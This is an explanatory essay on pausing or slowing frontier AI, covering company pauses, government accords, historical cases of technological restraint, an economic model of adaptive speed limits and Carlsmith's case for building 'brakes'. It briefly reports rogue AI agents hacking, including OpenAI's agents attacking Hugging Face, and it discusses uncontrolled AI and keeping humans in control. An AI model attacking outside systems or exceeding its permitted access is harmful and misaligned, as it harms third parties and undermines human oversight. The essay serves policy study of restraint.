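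People also disagree about what a pause is for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By that standard, an 11-day halt succeeded if the repairs worked. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants people to stay in charge of their civilisation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes him as saying this would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", so none of the pauses was nearly long enough by his standard.

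Both companies are hard to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, says in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI says it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Both companies have let in outside evaluators, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

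### What governments have done

In July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted a means of slowing AI development that could be used later. This was much less than the 2023 letter called for, which may be why company leaders could sign the new one.

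President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. That same day, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. These measures would not by themselves slow AI development, but an auditor could make it easier to check whether companies were complying with a later limit.

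The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The agreement may stop a rogue agent from starting an international crisis, but neither government has announced that it will limit its own AI. The dialogue has therefore had no visible effect on the speed of development, though a few months is too soon to expect one.

Company leaders now say they want binding rules. Amodei proposes a federal law that would let an agency block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. The law would cover only the leading companies, and he has not said where the limits should be.

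In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. They suggest basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−*a*)

Here *a* is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computing to measure and the result is hard to dispute, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that regulators would need other tests too.

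Congress had passed no such law by early December. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and says calls for restrictions are growing.

Local governments have gone further by refusing to let companies build data centres. By March 2025, according to a group called Data Center Watch, local opposition in the United States had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Residents usually object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and a company can often satisfy them by building somewhere else.

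Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and began to allow a few again in 2022. Companies still wanted to serve customers in the region, so many of them built in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. Johor had hardly any data centres before and now has one of the largest clusters in South-East Asia. The moratorium saved Singapore some electricity, but it mostly moved construction to Malaysia.

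## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

Nobody has yet tried a long or general halt to AI, so evidence about one has to come from other technologies. How useful that evidence is depends on whether the cases people remember are typical and whether AI resembles them.

### Forgotten restraint and false restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often restraint happens. The hydrogen bomb is widely known, but weapons that planners dropped get little attention, and some proposals left no public record. Even when historians find an abandoned proposal, they may assume that it would never have worked, and that its backers would have raced to build it if it could.

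People also forget failed predictions. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls how *Wired* magazine promoted human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, told *Wired*'s readers that fear of clones was "just another form of racism". Almost thirty years later, no human clone is known to exist.

Maas names about twenty technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and he is working on a longer list. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee rejected OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

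Such lists can also make restraint look more common than it was, because many abandoned technologies were useless or cost too much. Grace gives the example of a machine for spreading caviar on roads, which nobody builds. DARPA changed its priorities for reasons that had little to do with fear of thinking machines. Maas also includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, although villagers in Tokugawa Japan kept thousands of guns. He credits treaties with ending weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War period, but the Americans stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before governments signed a treaty against it.

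Maas anticipates some of this criticism. He calls his work preliminary and accepts that cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility explain many of the cases. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only "a few cases".

An invented example shows how much the two errors matter. Suppose governments consider 100 weapons, build 60 and drop 40. If historians write about 54 of the weapons that were built and six of those that were dropped, readers will think governments drop one weapon in ten, when the real figure is two in five. But if 30 of the 40 dropped weapons would never have worked, governments gave up 10 of the 70 weapons they could have had, or one in seven. If only 10 would never have worked, governments gave up 30 of 90, or one in three. The true rate depends on why governments dropped each weapon, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

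A list of abandoned technologies can disprove the claim that nobody ever holds back, but it can't show how often people do. To learn that, researchers have to start with everyone who considered a technology and find out how many held back. They have come closest with nuclear weapons, where they have tried to count every programme, including those that governments cancelled.

### The search for resisted temptations

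AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has a stricter rule than Maas for which cases count. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. This excludes technologies that nobody wanted. But the researchers pick promising examples of restraint, so their collection can't show how often people give in to temptation.

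By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each:

| Technology | Value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents, and local protests that grew into national ones |
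| Challenge trials of covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but earn little credit for benefits |

In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. Nobody had yet studied eleven other plausible cases, including airships and nuclear explosions in construction.

These estimates are very rough. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) puts the cost of blocking nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, which is above the range in the table. Korzekwa considers it a more serious problem that it's unclear who could have collected the money. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier might have been worth trillions to the world, but its maker would have earned only a small part of that. AI companies can charge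 their customers directly, so they probably face a stronger temptation.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulations support them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might not survive the scandal. Scientists seem to have the most influence at an early stage. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Making AI research taboo now would be much harder, because many people have already built careers on it.

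Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its improvement. Costs often fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 percent, ten doublings cut the cost to about 11 percent of its original level, while an industry that stops after three doublings only cuts it to 51 percent. The cost of nuclear reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. Korzekwa isn't sure that the same would be true of AI, since companies may be able to develop dangerous systems without selling them widely.

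Partial success may also be worth less with AI. If a government blocks nine reactors out of ten, it prevents about nine tenths of the nuclear waste. But if a single uncontrolled AI could endanger everyone, blocking nine projects out of ten might only postpone the disaster until the tenth was ready. In that case, confining AI to a few countries, as governments have done with nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

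### Eight cases and AI compared

The table compares frontier AI with eight earlier cases on the features that seem to matter most. Nobody has measured these features on a common scale, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Case and result | Who could do it? | Easy to detect? | Chokepoint | Profit along the way | Military value | Substitute | Public aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: confined | Dozens of states | Usually | Uranium and plutonium | Little | Very high | An ally's protection | Strong |
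| Biological weapons: confined, with cheating | Most states | No | None | None | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Very strong |
| Blinding lasers: confined | Many states | Partly | None | Little | Modest | Rifles, other lasers | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974: delayed | Several laboratories, soon many | Through publication | Research grants | Little at first | Unclear | Safer experiments | Mixed |
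| Human cloning: prevented so far | A few laboratories | Partly | None | Little | None | Donated eggs or sperm | Very strong |
| CFCs: almost ended | A few large producers | Yes, from the air | The producers | High | Very low | Yes, once firms had developed them | Strong by 1987 |
| Nuclear power: stalled in many countries | Dozens of countries | Yes | Reactor builders | Only after years of building | Indirect | Coal, gas, wind, sun | Varies by country |
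| Solar geoengineering: experiments delayed | Many governments | Yes, at full scale | None | Little | Low | Cutting emissions | Strong |
| Frontier AI: undecided | A few companies in two countries | Partly | Advanced chips | Very high | Probably very high | Partial | Moderate |

Few companies can build a frontier model, but many people can run something almost as good soon afterwards. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Prices have also dropped. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens (pieces of words) in about two years.

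It therefore matters whether the danger lies at the frontier or at some fixed level of ability. The frontier may stay limited to a few developers because it keeps getting more expensive to reach, while more and more people can reach any fixed level. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms among the likely causes.

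Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI has tracked the biggest ones since late 2025 with satellite images and building permits. But as Korzekwa notes, it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. An inspector would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

AI also earns money at every stage, which the atomic bomb did not. The income from each model helps pay for the next. But a company with customers and shareholders has a lot to lose by breaking the law.

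Some of AI's military value is still only expected, but governments are paying for it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such spending may be enough to start the kind of competition Dafoe described, even if the systems prove less useful than hoped.

Mechanize claims that AI tools that help workers can't substitute for agents that do whole jobs, but Drago disputes this. If tools are nearly as good, a country would lose little by giving up autonomous agents. But if firms with agents can easily undercut firms with tools, the substitute will fail in the markets where people most want AI.

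The public is uneasy about AI but not as hostile to it as to cloning. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only a tenth said the opposite. That October, however, OpenAI said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. An accident could turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl turned Italians against nuclear power.

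Maas thinks several features that favour restraint are weak or absent in AI. Governments and companies have given up a technology more easily when its payoff was distant and uncertain, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that made weapons bans possible. He therefore sees restraint as a backup worth studying, but does not claim it would be easy or wise. He was writing two months before the United States restricted chip sales to China, and a chokepoint is the feature in AI's row that most favours restraint.

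A sceptic could add that no earlier restraint faced all of AI's difficulties together: there is no agreed proof of the danger, the economic cost could be enormous, and rival powers would have to agree quickly. This is a good reason to expect restraint to be harder than it was for CFCs or blinding lasers, but a weaker reason to call it impossible, because every new technology has a new combination of features. The economic cost also depends on what a ban covers. A ban on training more powerful models would mean giving up future gains, but businesses could keep the models they already use.

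### A speed limit

Most proposals for restraining AI would slow it down for a time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what kind of slowing works best when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. They distinguish between learning by doing, which means using the technology on a larger scale and seeing what happens, and learning by waiting, which means keeping the scale fixed and learning more as time passes. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in their model can reduce the scale again, while waiting postpones the benefits.

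A simple invented example shows why irreversibility makes delay valuable. A technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and worth 100 units, and a 20 percent chance of doing 300 units of harm. People can expand it now or in a year, but whatever they add in a year counts for 10 percent less. If they go to full scale now, the average result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 units. If they start at a tenth of full scale, they learn within the year whether the technology is harmful, and can stop at that scale if it is.

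| Choice now | Average result if time alone reveals the danger | Average result if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 20 | 20 |
| One tenth of full scale | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Wait | 72 | 18 |

Going ahead at full scale looks worthwhile, but keeping the option to stop is worth much more. Economists call this the option value of delay. Waiting is slightly better than starting small if time alone reveals the danger, and much worse if it doesn't. Starting small is therefore safer for someone who doesn't know which will happen.

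The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has a harder problem, because a company controls the technology. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. The regulator could tax the company, cap the technology's size permanently, or set an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap that changes as evidence comes in. To find the cap, she works out how far she would expand the technology at each date if she controlled it and had only her own information.

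Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however strongly its interests diverge from society's in these ways. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have a reason to keep the option of stopping, perhaps because it has learned something worrying. Society is less keen on risk than the company, so it would want the company to slow down too. They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, no other policy gives this guarantee and is also one the regulator would want to keep as events unfold.

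The biologists' rules of 1976 worked rather like an adjustable limit, because the NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated. The British law on road locomotives was closer to a fixed limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes that enforcement works. A company that exceeds the limit faces an infinite penalty, so it never does, and the regulator can always see how far the technology has gone. They leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor or enforce it. Their model also has only one company, so nobody can overtake it while it waits. The proof therefore supports a speed limit that a government can impose on everyone who matters, but it offers little evidence about one that binds only some of them.

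In the June 2026 version of their paper, written before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they said that the 2023 call for a pause now seemed premature, because more powerful models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

### Carlsmith's case for building brakes

A March 2026 essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, deals with the enforcement problems that the model leaves out. Carlsmith argues that making AI safe takes time, and that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, people who rule out slowing down are planning to die in those scenarios. He therefore wants governments and companies to build "the brakes" now, so that they can use them if the evidence gets worse.

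Delay also has drawbacks, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith weighs these against the benefits with a simple calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would end all these deaths, another year of delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. He puts the yearly risk to civilisation from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent, so if the goal is civilisation's survival, the year would only have to reduce the AI risk by more than 0.1 points.

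If a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, the delay is clearly worth it on Carlsmith's figures. Nick Bostrom considers only people now alive and uses an annual risk of death of 2.5 percent, which makes the same delay not worth it. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high and that future generations should count for a lot. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by several years. But he criticises advocates who would demand near-certain safety before development resumes, because each extra year eventually reduces the risk by less.

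#### How long a halt could last

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use the chip chokepoint to hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. Better algorithms would gradually weaken its grip. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If the leader stops and a secret project keeps improving its algorithms at that rate, the project catches up after

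months = 8 × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ secret project's)

A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth about 53. But estimates of the halving time range from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a hundredth might need from just under three years to almost eight. A halt could slow this progress by reducing the chips available for experiments, while AI systems that do research could speed it up.

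Chips resemble the uranium in the earlier weapons cases, and algorithms resemble the germs because a government can easily hide a small group of researchers. Carlsmith himself makes the comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention. He is hopeful about limiting computing power for a few years but doubtful about a ban lasting decades.

A few years may be too short for some plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban, want to use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can work out how to make AI safe. Carlsmith expects that to take more than ten years. He would rather use AI systems to speed up safety research, which means that a halt must allow some work on advanced AI. This makes the rules harder to write and easier to evade.

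#### What could go wrong

If only careful developers stop building AI, others who are careless may take the lead. Carlsmith worries that democracies could regulate themselves while authoritarian governments catch up and eventually use AI to gain permanent power. He thinks some people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

An agreement between rivals would have to let AI development restart when it was safe enough. Within one country, a company could show its safety evidence to a regulator without revealing its secrets to competitors, much as aircraft makers do. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between the United States and China, because each would fear that inspectors might pass its methods to the other, which would use them in a secret project.

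The rivals could avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. Either would give very few people enormous power. This is one of Carlsmith's greatest worries about restraint, especially if one country enforces the limits through AI-powered military dominance. He suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He points out that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in a company or a government.

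Strict enforcement could be dangerous in other ways. Carlsmith considers placing approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement broke down. That might deter cheating, but it would also give governments targets to bomb in a crisis. Governments would also need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary" to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. A halt of a few years could rely mostly on watching chips and large data centres. As it went on, governments would have to find smaller and smaller projects and watch ordinary researchers more and more closely.
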